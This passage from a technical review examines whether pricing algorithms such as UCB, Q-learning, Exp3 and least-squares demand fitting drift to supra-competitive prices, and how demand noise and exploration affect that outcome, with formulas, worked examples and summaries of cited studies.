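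The requirement that the probabilities settle is essential. In a counterexample, both sellers charge the high price with probability 0.99 in even periods and 0.51 in odd ones. Their draws are independent within each period, but their prices are correlated over time because both sellers are more likely to charge the low price in odd periods. Synchronicity is 0.83 at the high price and 0.48 at the low price. These values favour the high price if β is 0.9 and γ is 0.2, but not in the two-price example, where the left-hand side of the condition is only 0.85.

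A shared schedule can also meet the condition in the two-price example. Suppose both sellers charge the high price from Tuesday to Sunday, and every Monday each independently charges the low price with probability three quarters. Synchronicity is then 0.97 at the high price and 0.75 at the low one, and the total is 1.08, so the condition holds. Experimenting at random therefore doesn't protect against high prices if the sellers experiment on the same days.

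### Experiments that fade out

Once a seller in a stable market knows which price is best, each random price reduces its profit, so it has good reason to stop experimenting. Many practical algorithms therefore become less random over time. Whether their prices end up high then depends on what the sellers happened to observe early.

The simplest case is explore-then-commit, which works like an A/B test. The seller charges random prices for a fixed number of periods, t, then adopts the price with the best average for good. While both sellers explore, all four combinations of prices are equally likely. Over many periods each synchronicity approaches one half, which gives 0.6 in the two-price example, far below the required 1. Both sellers can still choose the high price if their random prices happen to match unusually often, but Douglas and colleagues prove that the probability of this falls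 exponentially with t. Their approximation is

probability ≈ exp(−Ct), where C = (1 − β + γ)² / (2[β² + (1 − γ)²] + (1 + β − γ)²)

In the two-price example, C is 0.64/3.04, or about 0.21, so the formula gives a probability of 12% after 10 periods of exploration and 0.2% after 30. The formula is more accurate about how fast the probability falls than about its level. After one period, it gives 81%, but the true probability is 25%, because each seller adopts the one price it has tried. After 10 periods, counting every possible sequence gives a probability of about 0.8%, compared with the formula's 12%.

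Demand noise makes high prices more likely here. Suppose each profit includes an error with a standard deviation of 0.58, the size Hansen and colleagues use at an SNR of 1. After 10 periods, a seller has tried each price about five times. The low price earns 0.096 more on average, but the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.37. Each seller therefore mistakenly prefers the high price about 40% of the time, and both choose it about one time in six, compared with less than one time in a hundred without noise. Sellers that have committed to a price cannot correct an early mistake, whereas UCB sellers can because they keep retrying prices.

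Epsilon-greedy bandits can also reduce their experiments gradually. Douglas and colleagues start epsilon at 1 and multiply it by a constant η, slightly below 1, in every period. Early prices are almost completely random, so both sellers come to favour the low price. As they experiment less, they charge the low price at the same time more often, and its average payoff falls towards γ. They rarely try the high price, so its average payoff stays near β/4, reflecting the early experiments, when the rival matched the high price in only about a quarter of cases. If γ is below β/4, the low price eventually looks worse and both sellers move to the high price. Making epsilon fade more slowly does not remove the effect, because the early matching rate approaches a quarter, not zero, as η approaches 1.

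In simulations of 10,000 periods, prices ended up high when γ/β was below about 1/4 and low when it was above. The two-price example, with a ratio of 0.75, is well within the competitive range. If the two prices are the Nash and joint-monopoly prices of the linear market, the ratio falls below 1/4 only when c exceeds about 93% of b, when the products are almost perfect substitutes. Sellers whose experiments fade therefore end up at high prices mainly in markets where competition would leave them very little profit.

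### Rules with no randomness

A deterministic bandit always makes the same choice when it has the same record, so Hansen and colleagues' argument about UCB sellers with identical records extends to other deterministic bandits. Douglas and colleagues prove that two sellers using the same deterministic rule always learn to favour the high price, provided the rule tries both prices and depends only on the profits at each price, not on their order.

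Breaking ties at random adds a little randomness in the first period, but not enough to prevent high prices in the version of UCB that Douglas and colleagues use, whose bonus is √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) with a fixed δ. If the sellers happen to start with different prices, each earns 0 at the high price and 1 at the low one. They return to the high price only if its bonus after one trial is larger than γ, which requires δ to be below exp(−γ²/2), or 0.84 in the two-price example. Only a seller that explores very little would therefore keep charging the low price.

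Two sellers with different versions of UCB, or different starting dates, no longer have identical records. Douglas and colleagues simulated both cases for 10,000 periods, drawing the payoffs at random:

| Difference between the UCB sellers | Simulations | Share ending with both favouring the high price |
|---|---|---|
| Different values of δ | 73,000 | 41.3% |
| One seller starts 1 to 99 periods earlier | 71,000 | 37.7% |

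The share changed little with a longer head start, from 38.6% for head starts under 20 periods to 36.0% for those of at least 80. These percentages are averages over artificial games, many with a very low γ, so they are weak evidence of how often real sellers would reach high prices. But they show that high prices can survive without identical records. The outcome changed erratically with small changes in δ or the payoffs, and the behaviour may be chaotic.

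### Q-learners that move together despite independent experiments

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that two sellers using epsilon-greedy Q-learning without memory can keep charging high prices even if their random experiments are independent and never stop. In their game, two players each have $2 and decide whether to invest it in a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and then split equally. Investing corresponds to charging the high price. Each player gets $2g if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets $g and the other gets $(2 + g).

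The players explored in 10% of periods. They learned not to invest at low values of g, but at high values they alternated unpredictably between long spells in which both invested and short spells in which neither did.

This happens because of how Q-learning updates its estimates. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the latest result. Banchio and Mantegazza keep the weight of the latest result, called the learning rate, constant at 0.05, so the estimate for a price mostly reflects the last 20 or so times the seller tried it. A seller that explores 10% of the time tries its favoured price 20 times in about 21 periods, but takes about 400 periods to try the other price 20 times.

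In the two-price example, profits are scaled from 0 to 1 and sellers give no weight to future profits. At the start of the cycle, both sellers favour the high price, and their estimates of its profit stay near 0.76. Each seller occasionally tries the low price and earns nearly 1, so its estimate for the low price climbs slowly until, for one seller, it passes 0.76. That seller switches to the low price. The rival now earns nothing at the high price, and after one period its estimate for that price drops from 0.76 to 0.72, which is often enough to make it switch too.

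Both sellers now earn 0.6 in most periods. They update the estimate for the low price almost every period, so it falls quickly. They rarely try the high price, so its estimate still mostly reflects the time when both were charging it. The high price soon looks better again, so both sellers return to it and the cycle restarts.

In what Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling, the sellers experiment separately but change their favoured price at nearly the same time, which raises synchronicity at both prices. In Hansen and colleagues' account of UCB, by contrast, the experiments themselves coincide.

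To analyse the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza derive a simplified model, called a fluid approximation, in which each update becomes very small and updates come very frequently. If the sellers start with the same estimates, coupling is possible only when the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8, the limit is 67%, far more exploration than sellers would normally use. The same calculation gives a limit of 18% for the two-price example. With 10% exploration, sellers in that example would favour the high price about 92% of the time. Synchronicity would be 0.95 at the high price and 0.61 at the low one, which puts the sellers at the boundary where both prices have the same average profit. Below the limit, the starting estimates also matter, and some lead permanently to the low price.

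Simulations suggest that coupling is less common than this formula implies. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, ran the same game with many combinations of exploration rates. Coupling was less likely when the two rates were very different, and it was not detected for g below 1.4. The two-price example has the same 18% limit as g = 1.2, so coupling may be rare there in practice.

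### Why the two results differ

Douglas and colleagues proved only that epsilon-greedy bandits never favour the high price permanently. Coupling is consistent with this theorem because coupled Q-learners don't favour the high price permanently either, although they charge it most of the time.

The theorem's proof also leaves open whether sellers that average all past profits could go through similar cycles. It shows which price would have the better average if the sellers' current preferences lasted forever, but these preferences may change before the averages settle. Suppose two sellers have tried the high price 10,000 times and the low price 1,000 times, with both averages near 0.76 and the low price just ahead. After 100 more periods at the low price, its average falls to 0.75, while the high price's average hardly changes. Both sellers would then return to the high price.

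The constant learning rate matters because it lets the second seller follow the first quickly. A Q-learner's estimate drops by 5% after one period without profit. A seller that averages 10,000 past profits reacts much more slowly. If its averages are 0.76 for the high price and 0.75 for the low one, it takes about 130 unprofitable periods to switch. Meanwhile, its rival earns close to 1 in almost every period at the low price, and a bandit that averages its whole history keeps those profits in its average. Epsilon-greedy sellers learned to favour the low price in Douglas and colleagues' example runs of 10,000 periods and in Hansen and colleagues' much longer simulations. The case that averaging prevents coupling therefore depends more on simulations than on the proof.

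Uneven updating is just as important. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a seller learns the low price in the prisoner's dilemma if it updates its estimates for both prices at the same rate. It can do this by calculating, after each period, what the other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the two-price example, a seller that had just earned 0.6 at the low price would record that the high price would have earned 0. Its estimate for the high price would then fall along with its estimate for the low price, and the sellers would not return to the high price. Banchio and Mantegazza use this result to explain simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. In those simulations, Q-learners reached supra-competitive prices if they updated only the price they had charged, but competitive prices if they updated all of them. However, a seller needs a good model of demand to calculate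 profits it did not earn.

### What noise does to coupling

The fluid approximation keeps only the average effect of each update. Random experiments still affect the result because they change how often a seller tries each price. But a zero-mean error in profit averages out, whatever its size, so demand noise cannot break the coupling in this model.

With a learning rate of 0.05, however, the estimate for a price the seller keeps charging still fluctuates, with a standard deviation about 16% as large as that of the noise. At an SNR of 10 this is 0.009 in the original units of the two-price example, small compared with the 0.048 difference between two high prices and two low ones. At an SNR of 1 it is 0.09, nearly twice that difference. Each seller would then often change its favoured price by chance, independently of its rival. This would have much the same effect as more exploration, which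 eventually ends the coupling. Strong noise may therefore lower prices for these sellers too. The simulations of the investment game do not test this, because profits there contain no random error. Banchio and Mantegazza also simulated two advertisers who choose which search keywords to bid on, with the value of a click redrawn at random in every auction. In 18 of 50 runs, each advertiser learned to stay out of the auction for the other's brand keyword, which Banchio and Mantegazza attribute to coupling. They did not vary the size of the random variation in click values.

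Q-learning gives another reason to expect coupling to survive small amounts of noise. UCB sellers without noise match because their records are identical, but coupled Q-learners can start with different estimates. When Banchio and Mantegazza changed one starting estimate very slightly, the sellers' later estimates changed completely, which is a sign of chaos. Even so, both sellers' estimates for the two prices stayed close to each other more than 90% of the time, and the sellers kept alternating between high and low prices.

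The result may not extend to very rare experiments. Conjeaud reports that Dolgopolov (2024) proved that two epsilon-greedy Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma almost always end up at the low price as exploration becomes vanishingly rare. Banchio and Mantegazza instead keep the exploration rate fixed and make each update very small. With rare experiments and larger updates, one seller's experiments are enough to end a spell of high prices. But sellers that have settled at the low price return to the high one only if both try it in the same period. If each seller tries it once in 200 periods, both try it together once in 40,000 periods.

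### When firms choose how much to explore

If randomness lowers prices, firms may not want to use it. In Conjeaud's model, two firms each choose an exploration rate to maximize their long-run average profit, and their Q-learners then compete without demand noise. Conjeaud proves that both firms earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of rates that neither firm wants to change alone.

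The proof depends on what happens if a firm never explores. If its rival does explore, the firm's algorithm eventually settles permanently at the low price. The rival also learns to favour the low price but sometimes charges a higher one at random, which raises the firm's profit above the competitive level and lowers the rival's below it. Because any firm can choose never to explore, every firm must earn more than the competitive profit in equilibrium. If neither firm explores, their randomly drawn starting estimates determine whether prices end up high or low, but average profits are above the competitive level, and neither firm gains by starting to explore.

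In simulations of a market with 15 prices, Conjeaud also found a second equilibrium, in which both firms explore more than would maximise their combined profit. A firm that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and can take advantage of its rival until the rival learns this too. This shortens the high-price spells and reduces profits, but profits stay above the competitive level. In a version of the investment game with more than two firms, equilibrium profits fell as the number of firms grew, which Conjeaud attributes to each firm having less to lose by exploring more.

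The theorem shows that profits are above the competitive level but doesn't establish by how much. It also depends on predictable profits, because the proof for two firms that never explore requires their estimates to change without randomness. If profits are noisy, a few low draws could make such a firm abandon the high price, and it would not experiment with that price again.

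## Learning rules proved to reach competitive prices despite noisy profits

Matched UCB sellers and coupled Q-learners evaluate each price using only the periods in which they charged it. Some learning rules instead estimate what every price would have earned over the same periods. Computer scientists have proved that sellers using such rules end up at or near the Nash price in several standard markets, and some of these proofs allow for noisy profits.

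### Regret

Regret measures what a seller has lost by not charging the best single price all along:

regret = total profit of the best fixed price − total profit earned

The first total takes the rival's actual prices as given. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per period shrinks to zero whatever the rival does. In the two-price example, two UCB sellers that both charge 0.8 do not meet this definition. Each earns 0.192 per period when it could have earned 0.24 by charging 0.4, so its average regret stays near 0.048 however long the market runs.

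In the linear market, low regret is enough to bring prices down. Suppose that in some period the two sellers' prices differ from the Nash price by x and x′. Had the first seller charged the Nash price instead, it would have earned bx² − cxx′ more. The corresponding gains for both sellers add up to

b(x² + x′²) − 2cxx′ ≥ (b − c)(x² + x′²)

Therefore, if both sellers' average regret shrinks to zero, so does the average squared distance of their prices from the Nash price. This assumes that no price is high enough for the demand formula to give negative sales. Zero-mean noise doesn't affect the argument, because it averages out to zero at any price a seller charges.

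Bichler and colleagues found the same pattern numerically. They computed coarse correlated equilibria, which describe the play that no-regret learners can settle into. With linear demand, these equilibria contained only prices near the Nash price. When the cheapest seller takes the whole market, they also contained dominated prices, for which some other price does better whatever the rival charges.

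### High prices without regret

Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that low regret alone does not guarantee competitive prices under logit demand, in which customers shift gradually towards the cheaper product. In their example, production costs nothing and every customer buys from one of two sellers. A seller charging p against a rival's p′ serves a share 1/(1 + e^(p − p′)) of the customers. The Nash price is 2, and no finite joint-monopoly price exists because customers never leave the market.

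Suppose both sellers charge 3 in seven periods out of eight and 21 in the eighth. They always split the customers equally, so each earns 1.5 at the lower price and 10.5 at the higher one, an average of 2.63. The best fixed price against this rival is about 18.2. A seller charging it would win most customers in the eighth period and almost none in the others, and would earn an average of only 2.14. Neither seller therefore has any regret, even though both always charge more than the Nash price. Nisan and Zerah prove that for any price, there are similar schedules in which both sellers always charge more than that price.

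Learners that follow such a schedule can still satisfy the no-regret guarantee. For example, each could keep to the schedule while its regret stays low and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if it rises too far. The theorem shows that the guarantee is too weak to rule out high prices, but it gives little reason to expect them from ordinary no-regret algorithms, because the designer has to build in the coordination.

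A stricter measure, swap regret, does detect the problem. It compares each price the seller charged with the best replacement for that price, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan explain in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019). Here, replacing 3 with 2.56 would raise profit in ordinary periods from 1.50 to 1.56, and replacing 21 with 18.2 would raise it in the eighth period from 10.5 to 17.2. No single fixed price would achieve both gains.

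### Mean-based rules

Another way to exclude the schedule is to restrict what a seller does next. Braverman and co-authors introduced mean-based algorithms in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), and Bichler and colleagues use a version that doesn't require the seller to know how long the market will last. Let α(p) be the average profit that price p would have earned over all past periods, including those in which the seller charged something else. An algorithm is mean-based if there is a sequence γ(t), falling to zero, such that

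whenever α(p′) − α(p) > γ(t), the probability of charging p in period t is at most γ(t)

In the schedule above, a constant price of 18.2 would have earned 2.14 on average, compared with 1.69 for a price of 3 and 1.31 for a price of 21. A mean-based seller would therefore abandon both scheduled prices. Matched UCB sellers also break the condition, because they keep charging 0.8 even though 0.4 would have earned more.

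Three well-known algorithms have mean-based versions:

- Multiplicative weights gives each price a weight that grows exponentially with the total profit it would have earned, and picks prices in proportion to their weights. It needs to know what every price would have earned.
- Follow the perturbed leader adds a random amount to each price's total and picks the highest.
- Exp3 is the bandit version of multiplicative weights. It sees only the profit from the price it charged and estimates the rest.

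Exp3 estimates the profit from each price by dividing the profit earned at that price by the probability of having charged it. Suppose a seller charges 0.4 with probability 5% while its rival stays at 0.8. Each time it charges 0.4, it earns 0.24 and records 4.8, and in all other periods it records zero for that price. The records average 0.24, the profit that 0.4 would have earned if the seller had charged it throughout. When the rival's behaviour changes over time, an ordinary average of the profits earned at a price need not equal what that price would have earned throughout.

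The division also magnifies noise. When a price has a 1% probability of being chosen, an error of 0.5 in profit becomes an error of 50 in the estimate, so the seller must not reduce exploration too quickly. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) proves that Exp3 is mean-based if its exploration rate falls to zero more slowly than √((ln t)/t). The paper's main example sets the rate to the fourth root of (ln t)/t, so about 6% of choices are still random after a million periods.

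Common practical versions of Exp3 keep the exploration rate constant, so every price has a fixed minimum probability. These versions are not mean-based, because the definition requires γ(t) to fall to zero. An epsilon-greedy seller with a constant epsilon fails the definition for the same reason. The theorem doesn't cover these algorithms, although both ended near the Nash price in Bichler and colleagues' simulations.

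### How the high prices drop out

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Bichler and colleagues prove that if all sellers use mean-based algorithms, play converges to correlated rationalizable prices. A price is in this set if it is a best reply to some belief about rivals' prices that includes only prices also in the set. "Correlated" means that the belief may link the prices of several rivals, which makes no difference with two sellers. In a game with finitely many prices, these are the prices that survive repeated elimination of dominated ones.

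The linear market with seven prices, from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, illustrates the elimination. The best reply to a rival's price p′ is (0.48 + 0.6p′)/1.8, and of two prices, the one closer to the best reply earns more.

| Round | Prices the rival may charge | Range of best replies | Prices eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.333 to 0.533 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.367 to 0.433 | 0.3, 0.5 |

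In the first round, 0.5 earns more than any higher price whatever the rival charges, and 0.3 earns more than 0.2. Once those prices are eliminated, 0.4 earns more than either 0.3 or 0.5, so only 0.4, the Nash price, is left. If the grid were 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and so on, the Nash price would fall between two grid prices, and both 0.35 and 0.45 would survive. Bichler and colleagues prove that, with linear demand, at most the two grid prices on either side of the Nash price survive in such cases.

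The sellers do not need to know the demand formula or do the elimination themselves. A price of 0.8 would have earned less than 0.5 in every past period, so a mean-based seller eventually charges it very rarely. Once both sellers have dropped the highest prices, most of their recent prices are between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.4 begins to look better than 0.5. Earlier periods with higher prices slow this change. A price of 0.5 earns 0.015 more than 0.4 when the rival charges 0.8, but only 0.003 less when the rival charges 0.5. It therefore takes five later periods with the rival at 0.5 to offset each early period with the rival at 0.8.

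Under the theorem, the share of periods in which all sellers charge surviving prices approaches 1, as does the probability that they all charge such prices in any one late period. This holds even if the sellers use different mean-based algorithms and enter the market at different times.

### Why noise only causes delay

Noise makes a seller take longer to recognise dominated prices, but it doesn't change which prices are dominated, because dominance depends on expected profit. As the seller collects more independent observations, the error in their average shrinks but the expected disadvantage of a dominated price does not, so the seller can eventually detect that disadvantage at any noise level.

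Bichler and colleagues' proof assumes that the random error in each period averages zero given the sellers' prices, is independent of errors in other periods, and stays within fixed limits or at least has finite variance. The errors in Hansen and colleagues' model meet these conditions at every SNR, but a slump in demand that lasts for weeks would violate independence. The formal conditions do not restrict how different sellers' errors in the same period are related, although Bichler and colleagues comment that these errors may be dependent "but not correlated".

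In the proof, noise adds a term to the maximum probability of charging a dominated price:

exp(−(t − 1)δ²/(32M²))

Here M is the gap between the highest and lowest possible profit, including noise, and δ is the smallest margin by which a dominated price loses. In the seven-price example, δ is 0.003. At an SNR of 10, M is about 0.46 and the extra term falls below 1% after 3.4 million periods. At an SNR of 1/10, M is about 20 and the term takes 6.7 billion periods to fall below 1%.

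These figures are worst cases because they use the smallest margins. A price of 0.8 earns at least 0.063 less than a price of 0.5, and with that margin the same formula gives about 7,700 periods at an SNR of 10 and 15 million at an SNR of 1/10. The learning rule should therefore drop the most harmful prices first, while noise mostly delays the last steps towards the Nash price.

Bandit sellers need longer still, because they must also estimate the profits they did not observe. Durmann and Kleber prove that no mean-based bandit algorithm can have a γ(t) that falls faster than 1/√t, because a price may become more profitable after the seller has nearly stopped trying it. To notice the change in time, the seller must try the price too often to keep its probability low.

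Their own version of Exp3 has a much weaker guarantee. The formula for γ(t) exceeds 1 for roughly the first three million periods when profits are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and there are seven prices to choose from. Since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee does not restrict the seller during that time.

Actual learning can be much faster than this. Bichler and colleagues called the known mean-based versions of Exp3 impractical because their exploration fades so slowly. In Durmann and Kleber's simulations, their version of Exp3 came close to the Nash price in reasonable time, while a mean-based relative of epsilon-greedy was much slower. The simulations covered ten runs of a market with 11 prices in which the cheapest seller took all the demand. Profits contained no random error, so the simulations don't show how much noise slows these algorithms in practice.

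### Avoiding prices that nearly always lose

Nisan and Zerah prove convergence under a weaker condition, called domination avoidance. They call a price δ-empirically dominated if some alternative would have earned strictly more in all but a share δ of past periods. An algorithm is domination-avoiding if, for any ε above zero, there is some δ above zero such that, in the long run, it charges δ-empirically dominated prices in at most a share ε of periods.

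This condition counts how often a price loses, while the mean-based condition depends on how much it loses on average. Suppose a price beats its alternative by 0.10 during the first quarter of the periods and loses by 0.05 afterwards. A mean-based seller must eventually drop this price because it loses on average, but a domination-avoiding seller may keep it because it won in a quarter of all periods.

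The example also explains an apparent contradiction about multiplicative weights. Nisan and Zerah point out that the algorithm is not mean-based if its learning rate falls over time, whereas Durmann and Kleber prove that it can be, but they describe different versions. Nisan and Zerah's version permanently weights each period's profit by that period's learning rate. If the rate falls as 1/√t, the first quarter of the periods counts as much as the other three quarters together, and the price in the example stays ahead. Durmann and Kleber's version applies the current rate to the whole history, so every period counts equally.

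Nisan and Zerah prove that domination-avoiding sellers stop charging any price removed by repeated elimination, where each round removes prices that a single alternative beats whichever remaining prices rivals charge. With logit demand, two such sellers end up within two grid steps of the Nash price. The class of domination-avoiding algorithms includes mean-based algorithms, Nisan and Zerah's version of multiplicative weights, and all algorithms without swap regret. The class also includes sellers that run a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each of a finite number of remembered situations, so remembering the rival's last price is not enough to sustain high prices.

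Nisan and Zerah also simulated the logit market from Calvano and colleagues' main study, with 15 prices and a million periods. Multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader converged to the Nash price, while Q-learners settled on much higher prices. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because the information differs too. Multiplicative weights uses the profit that every price would have earned, while a Q-learner gets only the profit from the price it chose.

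Nisan and Zerah attribute the Q-learners' high prices to foresight. A Q-learner with memory may forgo a profitable price cut because it estimates that the cut would lower later profits. A domination-avoiding seller cannot do this. The explanation fits the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' study, but Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners kept prices high without memory.

### Which guarantees survive noise

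Nisan and Zerah's proofs assume that the sellers' prices determine profits exactly. To show that standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, they also assume a minimum gap between any two unequal profits. Random demand can also undermine the domination-avoiding condition. Suppose a seller's rival charges 0.8 and random demand adds z units to the seller's normal sales. The seller earns 0.192 + 0.8z at the high price and 0.24 + 0.4z at the low one, so the high price earns more whenever z exceeds 0.12. If that happens in one period out of ten, the high price is no longer empirically dominated for small values of δ, and a domination-avoiding seller may keep charging it. A mean-based seller may stop charging it, because the low price still earns 0.048 more on average.

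Some of the individual algorithms should still work when profits are noisy. Swap regret is a sum of profit differences, so zero-mean errors average out. Sellers with no swap regret converge to correlated equilibria, and Bichler and colleagues prove that these equilibria contain only correlated rationalizable prices. Errors should also average out in Nisan and Zerah's version of multiplicative weights, but their proof doesn't cover noisy profits.

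| Sellers' algorithms | Exact profits | Noisy profits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-based | Proved to reach the Nash price or nearby | Proved under Bichler and colleagues' conditions |
| No swap regret | Proved | Follows if zero-mean errors cancel |
| Multiplicative weights, Nisan and Zerah's version | Proved | Likely, but not proved |
| Domination-avoiding in general | Proved | The condition may no longer exclude high prices |
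| No regret, with no further condition | Depends on the market | Depends on the market |

For logit demand, Bichler and colleagues show that the surviving prices lie between the lowest and highest Nash prices on the grid, but not how far apart those two prices can be. Nisan and Zerah's limit of two grid steps depends only on the market, so it holds whatever algorithms the sellers use. Together, the results imply that mean-based sellers with noisy profits also end up within two grid steps of the Nash price. On a grid of 15 prices running from the Nash price to the joint-monopoly price, two steps are a seventh of the distance between those prices.

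All of these guarantees require every seller to use a suitable algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* considers a market where one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and its rival then chooses a pricing policy suited to that algorithm. Monopoly-like prices follow even if the rival draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the first seller. Durmann and Kleber show that Exp3 can be both no-regret and mean-based, so a seller whose algorithm reaches competitive prices against others of its kind can still end up at high prices against a rival that chooses its policy this way.

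## Sellers that fit a demand curve without rivals' prices

A seller that fits a demand curve estimates what every price would earn, including prices it has rarely charged. But when its price and its rival's are positively correlated, it underestimates how much its own price affects its sales. Baek and colleagues prove that this correlation often arises, and leads to prices above the Nash level, even when the sellers begin with independent random prices and demand is noisy.

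The estimate-then-optimize routine repeats three steps in every period:

1. Fit the line sales = A + Bp to all of the seller's own past prices and sales by least squares.
2. Charge the price that maximises profit along that line, which is −A/(2B). If the fitted slope is not negative, charge the highest price allowed.
3. Add the new price and the resulting sales to the data.

The routine involves no deliberate experiments. Prices change only because the fitted line changes.

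The examples below use a market from Wu and Zeevi's simulations, with a = 2.5, b = 1 and c = 0.4. Each seller earns 2.44 per period at the Nash price of 1.5625 and 2.60 at the joint-monopoly price of about 2.083.

### Which prices can persist

In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) studied two sellers who each estimate demand as a function of their own price alone. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate demand, prices converge to the Nash price, the joint-monopoly price, or one of many other limits that depend on the starting conditions.

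A calculation shows why the sellers' prior knowledge matters so much. Suppose each seller has been charging 1.8 and selling 2.5 − 1.8 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 1.42 units. Of those units, 0.72 are due to the rival's price, which neither seller's model includes.

| What each seller takes as known | Line fitted at a price of 1.8 | Next price | Where prices come to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope, −1 | 3.22 − p | 1.61 | Nash price, 1.5625 |
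| True intercept, 2.5 | 2.5 − 0.6p | 2.083 | Joint-monopoly price, 2.083 |
| Neither | Depends on earlier prices | Depends on earlier prices | Many possible prices |

A seller that knows the slope adds the 0.72 units to the intercept, treating them as sales it would make at any price. This is correct if the rival's price stays fixed, so the seller charges the best reply to that price. A seller that knows the intercept has to attribute the same units to the slope. It concludes that raising its price to 1.8 reduced its sales by only 1.08 units, when the increase alone would have reduced them by 1.8, and it raises its price to the monopoly level.

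If the sellers estimate both numbers, the split depends on how their past prices were correlated. Baek and colleagues show that any common price from a/(2b) up to the joint-monopoly price can then persist. In the example, this range is from 1.25, when past prices were perfectly negatively correlated, to 2.083, when they were perfectly positively correlated.

The sellers can also settle at different prices. According to Wu and Zeevi, who restate the equations of Cooper and colleagues, each of these prices satisfies (2b − cr)p = a + cp′, where each seller has its own value of r. Suppose the two sellers' prices have a correlation of 0.87, and the second seller's price has had three times the variance of the first's. Then r is 1.5 for the first seller and 0.5 for the second, and the prices settle at 2.33 and 1.91. The second seller earns 2.91. Cooper and colleagues show that sellers can be better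 off with the wrong model than at the Nash outcome, but in this example the first seller earns only 2.17, less than at the Nash price.

These results describe where prices can stay, not where they are likely to go. For their most general case, Cooper and colleagues choose a target price and then construct a short history that keeps prices there. Three periods are enough:

| Period | First seller's price | Second seller's price |
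|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

Here r is 0.5. Both sellers fit a slope of −0.8 and find that their best price is about 1.79, the average of their past prices. Charging that price again adds an observation at the average. If it lies on the fitted line, it changes neither the average nor the slope, so both sellers keep charging 1.79. A similar history centred on 1.39, with an r of −0.5, would hold prices at 1.39, below the Nash price. The construction gives no reason to expect one history more than another, and the histories that hold prices above Nash already contain the positive correlation that needs explaining.

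The construction also requires demand without noise. Three prices so close together provide little information about the slope. Random sales shocks with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 3.5% of sales, would give the fitted slope a typical error of 0.35. An error that large changes the next price from 1.79 to 2.49 if the line is too flat, or to 1.51 if it is too steep. Noise would therefore usually move the sellers away from these prices, and they would then collect very different data.

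### Independent exploration and the fluid limit

Baek and colleagues start from an ordinary price history instead of a constructed one. In each of the first K periods, every seller independently draws a random price around its own average. This phase can represent any earlier price variation, such as prices managers set by hand. For the next T periods, the sellers follow the three-step routine without experimenting.

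Random shocks affect sales in every period. A seller must not be able to predict its next shock from past prices and sales, and the variance of the shocks must stay below some limit, however high. Different sellers' shocks can be related, so a holiday that raises everyone's sales is allowed if sellers cannot predict it from past data. A slump that lasts for weeks is not allowed, and Baek and colleagues leave persistent shocks to future work.

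To see where prices tend to go, they let K and T grow together in a fixed ratio. Prices then approach a path that random events no longer affect, which they call the fluid limit. Demand noise drops out because it reaches a seller's price only through the fitted line. After K periods of exploration, the typical error that noise causes in the slope is

(standard deviation of demand shocks) / (standard deviation of exploration prices × √K)

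Doubling the noise doubles this error, but quadrupling the exploration halves it. With unlimited exploration, the path is therefore the same for any finite amount of noise.

Along that path, each seller's price depends only on the sellers' average past prices and on how those prices have varied together. The sellers explored independently, so their exploration prices are uncorrelated (r = 0) and the fitted slope is correct. Each seller therefore starts the exploitation phase by charging the best reply to its rival's average exploration price. The move from exploration to exploitation then creates correlation between the prices. Without that correlation, repeated best replies would make prices converge to the Nash price.

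Suppose both sellers explored for 100 periods around an average price of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows the prices they set next, without demand shocks and assuming that the random exploration prices had exactly their expected averages and spread.

| Period of exploitation | Average past price | r | Fitted slope | Price charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.49 |
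| 2 | 1.203 | 0.25 | −0.90 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1.207 | 0.48 | −0.81 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.217 | 0.77 | −0.69 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.251 | 0.93 | −0.63 | 2.02 |

In the first period, both sellers raise their prices from about 1.2 to 1.49, the best reply to 1.2. Sales fall by less than either had predicted, so both fit a flatter line and raise their prices again, which adds to the correlation.

One joint increase has such a large effect because least squares gives the most weight to prices far from the average. A price 0.29 above average affects the estimated slope as much as about 34 typical exploration prices. Prices pass the Nash level in the second period and come within 0.07 of the monopoly level by the tenth, when more than 90% of each seller's data still comes from independent exploration.

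### Why the correlation persists

Both sellers in this example wanted to raise their prices after exploration. Baek and colleagues' main theorem covers all starting points from which every seller first moves its price in the same direction. These starting points form two regions, which they call best-response cones. In the upper cone, every seller's average exploration price is above its best reply to its rivals' average, so all sellers start by cutting their prices. In the lower cone, every seller's average is below its best reply, so all sellers start by raising their prices.

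| Average exploration prices | Best replies | First moves | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.4 | 1.53 and 1.49 | Both up | Lower cone |
| 1.8 and 2.0 | 1.65 and 1.61 | Both down | Upper cone |
| 1.2 and 2.0 | 1.65 and 1.49 | One up, one down | Neither |

If the fluid limit starts in the upper cone, prices stay above the Nash price throughout the exploitation phase. If it starts in the lower cone, prices are initially below or close to the Nash price, but after a finite time they rise above it and stay there.

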